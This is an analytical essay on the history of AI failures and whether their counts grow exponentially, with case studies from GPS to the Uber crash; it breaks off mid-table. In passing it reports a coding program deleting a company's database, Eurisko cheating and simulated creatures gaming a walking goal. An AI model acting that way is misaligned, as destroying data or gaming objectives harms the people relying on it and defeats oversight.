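# AI failures since 1959: their history, their recurrence, and whether they grow exponentially

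## The claim that AI failures grow exponentially and how to test it

An AI failure occurs when an artificial intelligence system does not perform acceptably at the task its makers built it for. Such failures are nearly as old as AI research. The General Problem Solver, a 1959 program, could not solve real-world problems. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported a nuclear attack, and in 2016 a Microsoft chatbot became abusive towards its users. Researchers and public bodies now keep lists and databases of these failures, and some of the best-known yearly totals have risen steeply.

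In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, published a timeline of sixteen AI failures and wrote that it "has an exponential trend". The second author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is evidently a joke. The paper also states that the same problems often return in later years, and predicts that failures will become more frequent and more severe in proportion to the capability of AI systems. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

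### What the 2016 paper claims

The exponential trend appears in Yampolskiy's timeline, which includes only the earliest known failure of each kind and excludes hacking and other deliberate causes. A second abusive chatbot, for example, would not be added. The timeline therefore shows how many new kinds of failure appear each year, which is different from the total number of failures. Either number could rise while the other stayed flat. The compiler also decides what counts as a new kind. A fatal self-driving car crash and a patrol robot's collision with a child have separate entries, though another compiler might group both under machines that hit people.

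The same list cannot support the claim that failures recur, because it omits repeats by design. Recurrence is also much easier to establish than exponential growth, since one well-documented later case is enough for each kind of failure.

The forecast is harder to pin down. Elsewhere the paper predicts that failures will "steadily increase", and *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (Yampolskiy, 2019) repeats that wording, which fits a straight line as well as an exponential curve. Growth "proportionate to AIs' capability" is exponential only if capability grows exponentially, and that depends on how capability is measured. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that capability doubles every seven months, which is more than a tripling each year, but adds that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks. If capability is measured by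 exam marks, which stop at 100%, the curve has to flatten. Because Yampolskiy didn't specify a unit of capability, almost any rise in failures can be taken as confirming the forecast.

The paper's general law, "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X", has no bearing on whether failures grow, because it holds for a system whose failure rate is constant and can hold for one that improves every year. Suppose a system fails at random, on average once in a million uses. The chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which is about 63% after a million uses and approaches 100% as n grows.

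Later versions changed the claim slightly. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) described an expanded timeline as showing exponential growth in severity as well as frequency, although the 2016 list has no severity scale. In Mind Matters' *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually*, Yampolskiy repeated the exponential claim and added that the timeline also points to the "AI Winter", a term for periods when interest in AI and funding for it fell sharply. Such a pause is hard to reconcile with a quantity that is supposed to grow by the same factor in every period.

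### Failures, incidents and hazards

Scott and Yampolskiy take their general definition of failure from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, under which a system fails when it does not perform its expected function, for a specified time and under specified conditions. A failure is an event, whereas an error is a standing condition, such as a wrong line of code, that may lead to a failure.

The 2016 timeline has a narrower criterion and includes only "failures of intended intelligence", meaning mistakes produced by the intelligence a system was designed to show. Some of these mistakes occur during learning, and others occur later, when the system is in use. In one often-repeated story of a learning failure, a vision system that was supposed to recognise tanks learned to tell apart the backgrounds of the photographs. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker exclude ordinary accidents with software and industrial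 robots because such accidents are not a direct consequence of intelligence, but their list includes a robot for handling car parts that killed a man in 2015.

Databases mostly count incidents rather than failures. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives the definitions used by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly harms health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights or other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. An incident is "serious" if it causes death or other grave harm, and a serious incident is an AI disaster if it disrupts a whole community, perhaps beyond its capacity to cope. These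 grades give at least a rough scale for claims about severity.

AI failures and AI incidents overlap only partly. When a champion-level Go program lost a game in 2016, it failed but harmed nobody. When a scammer clones a voice to rob someone, the cloning software may work as intended, but the OECD counts the event as an incident because its definition covers misuse. A rise in AI-assisted fraud can therefore raise the count in an incident database without adding anything that would qualify for Yampolskiy's timeline.

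The databases also differ on what counts as an incident. The OECD classifies a near miss as a hazard, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts reports from anyone, classifies it as an incident. Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026) gives the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, the event usually does not count. Under the guide, editors also consider whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system, and they normally exclude errors that stay inside testing. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents, and found no consensus definition as of July 2025.

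### A one-byte counter

All these definitions assume that people can tell an AI system from other software. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave six patients overdoses in the 1980s, shows how hard that can be. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traced the last accident, at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, to a counter stored in a single byte. During setup, one routine ran several hundred times and added 1 to the counter on each pass. The software checked the position of the upper collimator, part of the apparatus that shapes the beam, only if the counter was not zero. Because a byte cannot hold a number above 255, the counter returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator pressed the "set" button at one of those moments, so the software skipped the check and the machine switched on its full 25 MeV beam with no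 target in place. The manufacturer fixed the fault by having the routine write a fixed nonzero number into the variable on each pass.

The Therac-25's code did not learn or infer anything. It falls outside the 2016 criterion, and Yampolskiy's article in Mind Matters excludes "bugs in code or mistakes in design". Yet Scott and Yampolskiy included the Therac-25 among their examples of AI failure. They argued that the meaning of "AI" shifts so much that anyone collecting failures must "cast a wide net", and that ordinary software can reveal ways in which AI might fail. The 2016 paper had already noted that, on the most extreme reading, any program with an "if statement" is a narrow AI and all its bugs are AI failures.

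European law defines AI differently. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that only carries out fixed rules written by people, which would rule out the Therac-25. They include expert systems, which reason from knowledge encoded by specialists, but exclude a classical chess program that searches ahead with hand-written evaluation rules. It is debatable whether they would include the General Problem Solver, and therefore the first entry in Yampolskiy's timeline.

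The same dispute surrounds MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX flight-control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to faulty sensor readings in two crashes that killed 346 people. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 3* covers MCAS, although an annotator found it unclear whether the software used modern AI methods or "sophisticated rules". The OECD's *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020) includes a machine-written explanation that MCAS qualifies because it makes automated decisions from sensor data, a criterion that a thermostat would also meet. The AI Incident Database also files the second crash as a "variant" of the first, so both appear under one incident number.

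Either a wide or a narrow definition of AI failure can give a sound measure of growth if it stays fixed, but the definition tends to change over time. Scott and Yampolskiy observed that fewer vendors call their products AI during an AI winter than during a boom. People might have treated a program's failure in 1990 as a computer fault, while a similar failure today makes news as an AI failure. Scott and Yampolskiy also quote the AI pioneer John McCarthy: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more." If McCarthy was right, systems stop being counted as AI once they work reliably, which leaves the unreliable ones in the category.

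### Exponential growth and its look-alikes

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. If it starts at N₀ and the factor per period is g, then after t periods it is

N(t) = N₀ × gᵗ

Taking logarithms gives log N = log N₀ + t × log g, which is why exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The doubling time is

T = ln 2 / ln g

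where ln is the natural logarithm and T comes out in the same periods as g. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the incident counts of the Stanford AI Index, an annual statistical survey: 149 in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The average yearly factor is √(362/149), or about 1.56, so T = 0.693/0.444, which is roughly 1.6 years or 19 months.

The formula gives a doubling time for any increase between two numbers, whether or not the growth is exponential. The invented figures below follow four different rules and are identical in the first year.

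| Year | Exponential (×1.5 a year) | S-shaped curve (ceiling 1,000) | Straight line (+50 a year) | Single jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 225 | 219 | 200 | 150 |
| 5 | 759 | 529 | 350 | 150 |
| 10 | 5,767 | 919 | 600 | 150 |

Straight-line growth adds the same amount each year, so its percentage growth shrinks, for example from 50% to 33% to 25%. A new reporting law or the launch of a popular product can cause a one-time jump, and an analyst who compares only the years before and after it will see a high growth rate.

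The S-shaped curve is the easiest of these to mistake for exponential growth. In its standard form, the logistic curve, growth at any moment equals r × N × (1 − N/K), where N is the current value, r is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. While N is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. The relative growth rate is still 90% of r when N is a tenth of the ceiling, and it falls to 50% of r by half the ceiling. Use of a technology often follows such a curve because the number of possible users is finite. In the table, the exponential and S-shaped columns differ by only 6 in year 2, which is less than the variation of about 15 expected by chance in a count of about 220 independent events.

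The same caution applies to the Stanford figures, because three yearly totals are too few to distinguish accelerating growth from a straight line. A straight line through the counts for 2023 and 2024 would have reached 317 in 2025, and the actual count was 362. If incidents arrived independently of one another, chance would give the difference between projection and count a standard deviation of about 38, not far below the observed difference of 45.

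*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) uses OECD data from January 2018 to October 2024 to project three scenarios for AI incidents. In the worst scenario, incidents grow exponentially and may pass 2,500 a month by 2030. The forecasting method is called exponential smoothing because it gives older observations exponentially less weight, so the name is not evidence that incidents grow exponentially.

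### Three factors behind every count

Even a perfectly exponential record would leave open what is growing. Any recorded count of failures is the product of three quantities:

recorded count = exposure × failure rate × reporting share

Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could occur, such as miles driven or questions answered. The failure rate is failures divided by exposure. The reporting share is the fraction of failures that reach the list or database. The equation is true by definition if every recorded event is a real failure and appears only once.

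Take an invented example. In one year people use a system a million times, it fails once in every thousand uses, and a database catches 10% of the failures. There are 1,000 failures and 100 records. The next year use doubles to two million, the failure rate falls by 30% to 0.7 per thousand, and the reporting share rises by a tenth, from 10% to 11%. Now there are 1,400 failures and 154 records:

2 × 0.7 × 1.1 = 1.54

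The record has grown by 54% while each use has become safer. If the same changes recurred every year for ten years, the record would grow exponentially, doubling about every 19 months and reaching about 75 times its original size, while a single use would become about 35 times safer.

Someone deciding whether to use the system needs the failure rate, while a hospital or regulator that must cope with the consequences needs the number of failures, which in the example rose by 40% in the first year. The 2016 forecast of rising "frequency" does not specify which it means. Growing use alone can make the forecast true if it means failures per year, but in the example it is false if it means failures per use. The aviation industry has long reported the per-use figure. According to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”*, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970.

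The reporting share is the least visible of the three factors. In January 1986, a hospital in Yakima wrote to the manufacturer of the Therac-25 about a patient's strange burns. The manufacturer ruled out a malfunction and said there had apparently been no similar injuries, though an overdose had already occurred in Hamilton, Ontario. Leveson and Turner recount that the hospital settled on "cause unknown" and recognised the overdose only a year later, after a second one there. A database compiled in 1986 would have missed the case, but one compiled in 1988 could have added it under its original date. This practice, called backfilling, changes the totals for past years.

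Records of AI failures are incomplete. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that events found in the news are probably only a subset of all incidents and hazards. *The Watchtower Imperative* calls current counts severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to stay silent and legal thresholds for reporting are high. Missing records do not distort the measured growth rate if the share of failures recorded stays constant. A database that records 1% of failures every year shows the same growth factor as one that records half. But the measured rate is distorted if that share changes, for example because more journalists cover AI or a new law compels disclosure. Epidemiologists face the same problem when more testing raises the number of known infections, and TIME reports that researchers are borrowing techniques from disease surveillance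 to interpret the noise in media reports of AI incidents.

Different kinds of evidence supply different parts of the equation. Case histories explain how a failure happened, and a series of similar cases can establish recurrence, but neither yields a rate. Hand-made lists and databases built from news reports supply only a recorded count. Surveys and company records can supply exposure, measured in users, miles or messages. Surveys and users' own posts also reveal failures that no newspaper printed, which gives some idea of the reporting share. Reports required by law help keep that share steady as long as the rules stay the same, and dividing their number by miles driven or operations performed gives an approximate failure rate in real use. Controlled tests measure the failure rate directly, because the tester fixes the number of attempts and records every failure, but they cover only the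 tasks in the test.

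## Documented failures from 1958 to 2009

Yampolskiy's 2016 timeline begins in 1959, but the longer list he published in 2019 begins in 1958, with "advice software" that deduced inconsistent sentences. The description fits the Advice Taker, a program that John McCarthy proposed that year at a conference in Teddington, England. McCarthy wanted to give a computer facts and advice as sentences of formal logic and have it deduce what to do. In his main example, the program works out that a man who is at his desk at home and wants to be at the airport should walk to his car and drive there.

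The Advice Taker entry does not describe a failure that happened in 1958. McCarthy's paper describes a program he hoped to write, so no software existed that could have deduced anything. The list cites Carl Hewitt's 2008 account of what went wrong in logic programming. In classical logic, a single contradiction among the stored facts does let a program derive any sentence, but this is a general difficulty for systems that reason by logic and is not tied to any particular event of 1958. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said after McCarthy's talk that the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas", but he was criticizing a proposal rather than a program that had failed.

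### The General Problem Solver

The General Problem Solver (GPS) ran, and its makers described it in detail. Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation started work on it in 1957 with Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology. Their earlier program, the Logic Theorist, could only prove theorems in logic. Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992) traces GPS's method to recordings of people who talked aloud while they worked on logic problems. These people kept comparing what they had with what they wanted, and chose their next step to reduce the difference.

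Newell, Shaw and Simon turned this habit into a procedure, means-ends analysis:

1. Compare the current state with the goal and find the differences.
2. Pick the most important difference.
3. Look up an operator, meaning a permitted action, that reduces that kind of difference.
4. Apply the operator if its conditions hold, then start again from step 1. If they do not hold, make them a new goal and solve that goal by the same four steps.

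The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that a later version of GPS solved, shows how the fourth step works. Three discs, small, medium and large, are stacked on peg A with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to peg C one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Suppose the program treats the position of the largest disc as the most important difference. It needs the operator "move the large disc to C", but two discs lie on top. Clearing them becomes a subgoal, so the medium disc has to go to B. The small disc is on top of the medium one, so the program moves the small disc first.

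| Move | Why the program makes it |
|---|---|
| 1. Small disc from A to C | It lies on the medium disc, which has to go to B |
| 2. Medium disc from A to B | It lies on the large disc, which has to go to C |
| 3. Small disc from C to B | It occupies C, where the large disc has to go |
| 4. Large disc from A to C | This removes the most important difference |
| 5. Small disc from B to A | It lies on the medium disc, which now has to go to C |
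| 6. Medium disc from B to C | This removes the second difference |
| 7. Small disc from A to C | This removes the last difference |

The program solves the puzzle in seven moves, the minimum, without making a mistake. It can do this because it works on the differences in order, starting with the largest disc, but a person has to supply that order. With the opposite order, it would put the small disc on C, treat that difference as settled, and then have to undo the move to get the medium disc there.

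Logic problems needed more preparation. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) follows the program as it tries to turn R·(¬P ⊃ Q) into (Q ∨ P)·R. In words, "R, and if not P then Q" has to become "Q or P, and R". Three steps are enough: swap the two sides of the "and", replace "if not P then Q" with the equivalent "P or Q", and swap the two sides of the "or". To find these steps, GPS has to detect that the first and third differences are in position and the second is in the connecting word. It also needs information about which rules of logic might reduce each kind of difference, which a programmer wrote into a "table of connections".

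According to the guide, the general core of GPS took up about 4,700 words of computer memory, a word being the machine's basic unit of storage. The material specific to logic took another 2,100, and the material for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which two groups cross a river in a small boat, took 900. The 1963 version could handle only these two subjects. Anyone adding a third had to supply the operators, the table of connections, the order of the differences and routines for comparing objects. Ernst and Newell's *GPS* (1969), a revision of a 1966 thesis, describes a later version that took on eleven kinds of task, including symbolic integration, parsing simple sentences and completing series of letters, though people still had to formulate each task for it.

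The other obstacle was the size of the search. If a solver has b choices at each step and the solution takes d steps, there are bᵈ possible paths. Over ten steps, three choices at each step give 59,049 paths, and six give about 60 million. Means-ends analysis cuts most of them off, but only when the table leads toward a solution. By Newell's figures, each goal took 100 to 150 words of memory and the working space was 16,000 words at most, so fast memory could hold no more than 160 goals at a time. A tree with three branches at every goal has 121 goals after four levels and 364 after five. The program could ease the limit by discarding unpromising goals and moving others to slower storage, but the number of possible paths still grew exponentially with the number of steps.

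GPS also searched in ways that people did not. Laird and Rosenbloom recount that its subroutines could not take account of the wider problem and would keep going deeper into a hopeless line of search. People often sketched a rough plan first and filled in the details later. Newell and Simon built an extended version that planned this way, but it never moved between plan and detail as easily as their human subjects did.

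The 2016 entry, that GPS "failed to solve real world problems", fairly describes these limits. GPS worked on formal exercises that a programmer had already translated into objects, operators and differences, and that translation is a large part of solving any practical problem. Its makers wanted it to do more. Newell wrote that the name reflected an aspiration to handle a wide range of tasks, and in his preface he connected the research, which the US Air Force sponsored, with military command and control systems.

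The entry is much weaker as the record of an event in 1959. Stanford's library holds a typescript of Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) dated 30 December 1958, and the two presented the report in Paris the following year. Laird and Rosenbloom date the first public talks on GPS to 1958, so the program had already been announced before 1959. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker name no occasion when GPS failed on a practical problem, and their only citation is Wikipedia's article on the program. GPS performed as expected on many of the exercises its makers set it, but the hope of extending one general method to everyday problems came to nothing. Newell did not hide this. The National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997) describe how he turned increasingly to the limitations of GPS and related programs, and to overcoming them.

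Later writers have also made the early promises sound more specific than they were. The *GPS* chapter of Peter Norvig's textbook on AI programming quotes Simon as saying of his creation that there were now machines that think, learn and create. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, found the remark in a 1957 talk. Newell, Shaw and Simon drew the first flowchart of GPS only in October of that year, so Simon probably meant the Logic Theorist.

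### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation is a clearer case of failure, because government offices were using it and a committee measured the results. From the 1950s, US defence and intelligence agencies paid for programs to translate Russian scientific papers into English. The early systems looked up words in a dictionary and applied rules to choose between meanings and reorder the words. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated one with about 250 words and six grammar rules, using sentences they had selected.

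Ordinary text contains far more ambiguity. In 1960, Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, gave the example "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that the pen must be a child's playpen, since boxes do not fit inside writing pens. Neither a dictionary nor a grammar contains this fact, and Bar-Hillel concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable.

In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the agencies funding machine translation research. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) judged the research by practical aims, such as lower costs, rather than by its scientific value. The committee found that no machine had produced a useful translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that there was no immediate prospect of one doing so.

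Hutchins (1996) reports in *ALPAC* that documents the Air Force put through its machine took 109 days to come back, mostly because people had to correct and produce the text afterwards, while outside translators took at least 65 days. Readers needed about twice as long for uncorrected machine output as for a good human translation. A human translator is paid once for a document, but slow reading takes up every reader's time, so the ALPAC committee calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. Eight translators found correcting machine output harder than translating from scratch, eight found it easier and six found it about the same. The main report quoted at length one who had saved no time.

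Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor but faults one of the committee's comparisons. ALPAC observed that output from four recent systems was less readable than the sentences from 1954. The 1954 system handled only a restricted set of sentences, while the newer ones translated unprepared text, and two of the four were still experimental. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of whether the technology had become worse. It does show how misleading a small demonstration can be. The committee's chairman, John Pierce, wrote that work with miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive in the past".

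Substantial US funding for machine translation stopped for about twenty years. ALPAC put past spending at about $20 million, though Hutchins estimates that only $12–13 million went to American research in the field. Nelson (1967), reporting for *Science*, found only a few American institutions still working on machine translation. The Air Force nevertheless kept its translation machine until 1970, then replaced it with another system, SYSTRAN. The 2016 timeline has no entry for any of this, although it mentions in passing that machine translation corrupts the meaning of phrases.

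### TALE-SPIN

Missing knowledge, the problem in Bar-Hillel's example, also caused failures in TALE-SPIN, a story generator that James Meehan wrote as a doctoral student at Yale and described in a 1977 conference paper. The user chose characters and gave one of them a need, such as hunger. The program then simulated the story by planning how each character would try to get what it wanted and applying rules to work out the consequences of every action. Another part of the program put the events into English.

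Meehan published TALE-SPIN's failed stories along with the good ones. In one, an ant slips into a river, and the story ends with "Gravity drowned." Each rule behind this ending was reasonable by itself. The program represented falling as gravity moving something, and it had a rule that anyone who moves an object to a place ends up there too, so gravity landed in the river with the ant. Another rule said that anyone in a river drowns unless they can swim, fly or call a friend. Gravity had no legs, wings or friends in the program, so it drowned.

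Other stories went wrong because the program lacked a rule. When a bird told a hungry bear that there was a beehive in a tree, the bear threatened the bird for not telling him where to find honey, because nothing in the program connected beehives with honey. After a repair, the bear went to the tree and ate the beehive. These were failures by the field's definition, since the program was required to produce sensible stories and did not. They harmed nobody, and Meehan recorded them because he thought they were instructive.

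### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system, Oko, falsely reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Oko was supposed to detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch. Its satellites viewed the American missile fields from a low angle, so that a rising rocket would show up against the darkness of space, and computers on the ground analyzed each signal to determine whether it was a launch. That night sunlight reflected off high clouds at an unusual angle, and the system classified the reflections as rockets.

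Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. He later said that he had not been certain. Afterwards, the designers added a check against a satellite in a different orbit.

The 2016 timeline accurately describes a warning system that "falsely claimed that an attack is taking place". It is less clear whether the software was AI, since Oko classified signals automatically but did not learn. The case also shows that a serious failure can go unlisted for years. The Soviet authorities kept it secret, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s, from a retired general's memoirs.

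### Admissions at St George's Hospital Medical School

Around 1980, Geoffrey Franglen wrote a program at St George's, a medical school in London, to decide which applicants should get an interview. He wanted to reduce the staff's work and make their decisions more consistent. He studied how the selection panel graded application forms and adjusted the program until its grades agreed with the panel's in 90 to 95% of cases. From 1982, the school used the program for all first-round screening.

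The panel had been marking down women and people from ethnic minorities, and the program did the same. The forms did not ask about race, so it used surnames and places of birth. It could deduct 15 points for a non-European name, and it deducted an average of three from women. At the end of 1986, two members of staff reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body that enforced the law against discrimination, which found the school guilty. Stella Lowry and Gordon Macpherson reported in the *British Medical Journal* in March 1988 that up to 60 of some 2,500 applicants a year may have lost an interview because of their sex or origin.

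They also pointed out that the program had introduced no new bias. Franglen built it to reproduce the panel's decisions, and it did that very well. It was clearly an AI incident, because its use harmed people and violated their legal rights. It was an AI failure only if its task was to choose suitable students fairly, rather than to agree with the panel. Writing the panel's habits into a program did help investigators, because they could read off the penalty for a foreign name, which no panel member would have written down.

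### The AI winters and the gaps in the record

The limits of GPS and machine translation affected the whole field. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill published a survey of AI for the Science Research Council, which paid for much of the country's university research. He argued that the results had fallen far short of the promises, mainly because of the "combinatorial explosion", the multiplication of possible paths that had limited GPS. According to one of the histories that Muehlhauser collected, Lighthill's report ended British government support for AI at all but two universities. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA also reduced its AI funding after Congress required it to concentrate on military needs.

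Historians disagree about how deep this first AI winter was. Muehlhauser found one account in which the disappointment began with ALPAC's 1966 report, and another in which the AI researcher Nils Nilsson describes 1975 to 1985 as boom years. In Nilsson's view, the prospect of useful applications kept total funding up.

Those applications were mainly expert systems, which store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. They descend partly from GPS, because Newell and Simon had found means-ends analysis too rigid to describe what their subjects did and had begun using such rules instead. One expert system, R1, helped the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' orders. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year.

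Enthusiasm for expert systems faded in the late 1980s. Collecting specialists' knowledge was slow, and the rules needed constant revision as products and procedures changed. A system could also give absurd answers to questions slightly outside its subject. Cheaper general-purpose computers ruined the market for the special machines that many expert systems ran on. Japan's ten-year Fifth Generation project, which had aimed to build intelligent computers, ended in 1992 without reaching its more ambitious goals. This period is known as the second AI winter, though many rule-based programs stayed in use under other names.

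The 2016 timeline has only three entries before 2010: GPS, the false alarm and Eurisko, a discovery program that found ways to cheat. It lists nothing between 1959 and 1982 or between 1983 and 2010. Yampolskiy has interpreted such gaps as a sign of the AI winter. A low count in those years could be due to fewer failures, fewer systems in use or fewer people looking for failures.

There is no sign that AI systems had become reliable in the years with no listed failures. The failures of machine translation, TALE-SPIN and the St George's program all date from those years. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker write that it is harder to find AI systems that don't fail, and mention spam filters and transcription software, which were both in use before 2010.

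The scarcity of AI systems partly explains the first gap. Few institutions had a computer in 1960, and the first version of GPS ran on a machine with 4,096 words of memory. Scarcity explains much less of the second gap. By 1988 Digital Equipment Corporation had 40 expert systems at work, and the chemical company DuPont had 100, with 500 more in development. The timeline includes no failures from those 140 working systems. The second gap also doesn't fit the history of funding well, because it begins at the height of the expert-system boom and continues for more than a decade after the start of the second AI winter.

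The number of recorded failures also depends on how much people looked for them. Before 2010, no public body or database collected AI failures as they happened, and each early case came to be recorded in a different way. The dates on Yampolskiy's lists refer to different kinds of events.

| Case | Year on the list | What happened in that year | How the case became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice Taker | 1958 | McCarthy proposed the program | A paper from 2008 on logic programming |
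| GPS | 1959 | Its makers presented a report on it in Paris | Their own reports |
| TALE-SPIN | 1977 | Meehan published a paper on it | His own examples |
| Soviet false alarm | 1983 | The false alarm itself | A general's memoirs in the 1990s |
| St George's | 1988 | The findings appeared in print | A complaint by two members of staff |

The harm at St George's began in 1982, so dating the case by its first full year of use rather than its publication would move it six years earlier. With so few early entries, choices like this change the shape of the curve. The later list fills some of the gaps by adding TALE-SPIN, St George's and Karl Sims's simulated creatures from 1994, which were supposed to evolve walking but instead grew tall and fell over. Each addition raises the early part of the curve and makes the later rise look less steep.

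## Documented failures from 2010 to 2026

Thirteen of the sixteen entries on the 2016 timeline fall between 2010 and 2016, beginning with the "flash crash" on the US stock market. The earlier GPS and TALE-SPIN were research programs, and their mistakes did their makers little harm. Most of the best-known failures after 2010 involved products, or prototypes on public roads, so the mistakes affected customers and passers-by. The kind of mistake also changed, from a photo program that attached an insulting word to a picture in 2015 to a coding program that deleted a company's database in 2025.

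The following cases were chosen because crash investigators, a tribunal, litigants, reporters or the companies themselves publicly described what went wrong. They therefore cannot show whether AI systems failed more often in 2025 than in 2015. The abusive chatbots Tay and Grok, wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches, and invented citations in court filings are equally well documented, but they belong to longer series of repeated failures.

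### Google Photos

Google Photos, launched in May 2015, automatically sorted users' pictures into albums by their contents. A month later Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in New York, found that it had filed pictures of himself and a friend under "Gorillas". He posted a screenshot on Twitter, and Google apologised.

Google never published a full technical explanation. An image classifier learns from labelled examples and gives a new picture the label that fits it best. Ordinary training penalizes every wrong label equally, even though this mistake is far worse than confusing two breeds of dog. Yonatan Zunger, the Google engineer who answered Alciné, said the company needed to recognize dark-skinned faces better and be more careful about which words it applied to people. In 2023 former employees told the *New York Times* that the training pictures had included too few Black people.

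Google's lasting remedy was to remove the label. In 2018 *Wired* tested the service on tens of thousands of animal pictures and found that searches for "gorilla", "chimp" and "monkey" returned nothing. The *New York Times* found the gorilla search still blocked five years later. Removing the label prevented the insult from recurring in that form, but it also left the program unable to find pictures of actual gorillas, as it was supposed to do.

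### Two deaths on the road

Cars could act physically on a perception error years before chatbots could do anything but produce text. The "self-driving car" listed in the 2016 timeline as having a deadly accident was a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, which combined cruise control with automatic steering and required the driver to keep watching the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

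On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left in front of a Tesla driving on Autopilot. The car ran under the trailer at 74 mph, which tore off its roof and killed the driver. The recorded data contained no sign that the car's systems had detected the truck, so Autopilot did not slow the car, the collision warning did not sound and the emergency brakes did not engage. Tesla had designed the emergency braking mainly to keep the car from hitting the back of a vehicle ahead. The US road safety regulator found no defect, because the system was not expected to brake for crossing traffic.

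Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed a message to hold the wheel seven times and went on to sound a warning chime six times, but just touching the wheel restarted the sequence. The driver's last input was to raise the cruising speed, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. The car then travelled more than two miles at 74 mph. Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to highways with entry and exit ramps. This road had ordinary junctions, but the software would have allowed automatic steering on it at up to 90 mph.

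The NTSB blamed the truck driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the Tesla driver disengage from driving for so long. In September 2016 Tesla changed the software to warn drivers sooner and, after three warnings, disable automatic steering for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. Crossing trucks remained a danger. In March 2019 another Tesla ran under a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, and again lost its roof, as the agency recorded in *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

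The Williston crash was clearly an AI incident, but whether it was also an AI failure depends on what the system's task was. The system did what its makers built it to do if its task was to follow a lane and avoid the vehicle in front, but it failed if its task was to drive safely on any road where the software let a driver turn it on.

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and an employee was in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB used the car's data to establish how the software had classified her and the path it had predicted for her.

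| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
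| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Two rules produced these predictions. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions, and without them it usually treated the object as stationary. If the classification then stayed at "vehicle" or "bicycle", the software predicted that the object would travel along its lane like other traffic. It could predict a mid-block crossing only for someone it kept classifying as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

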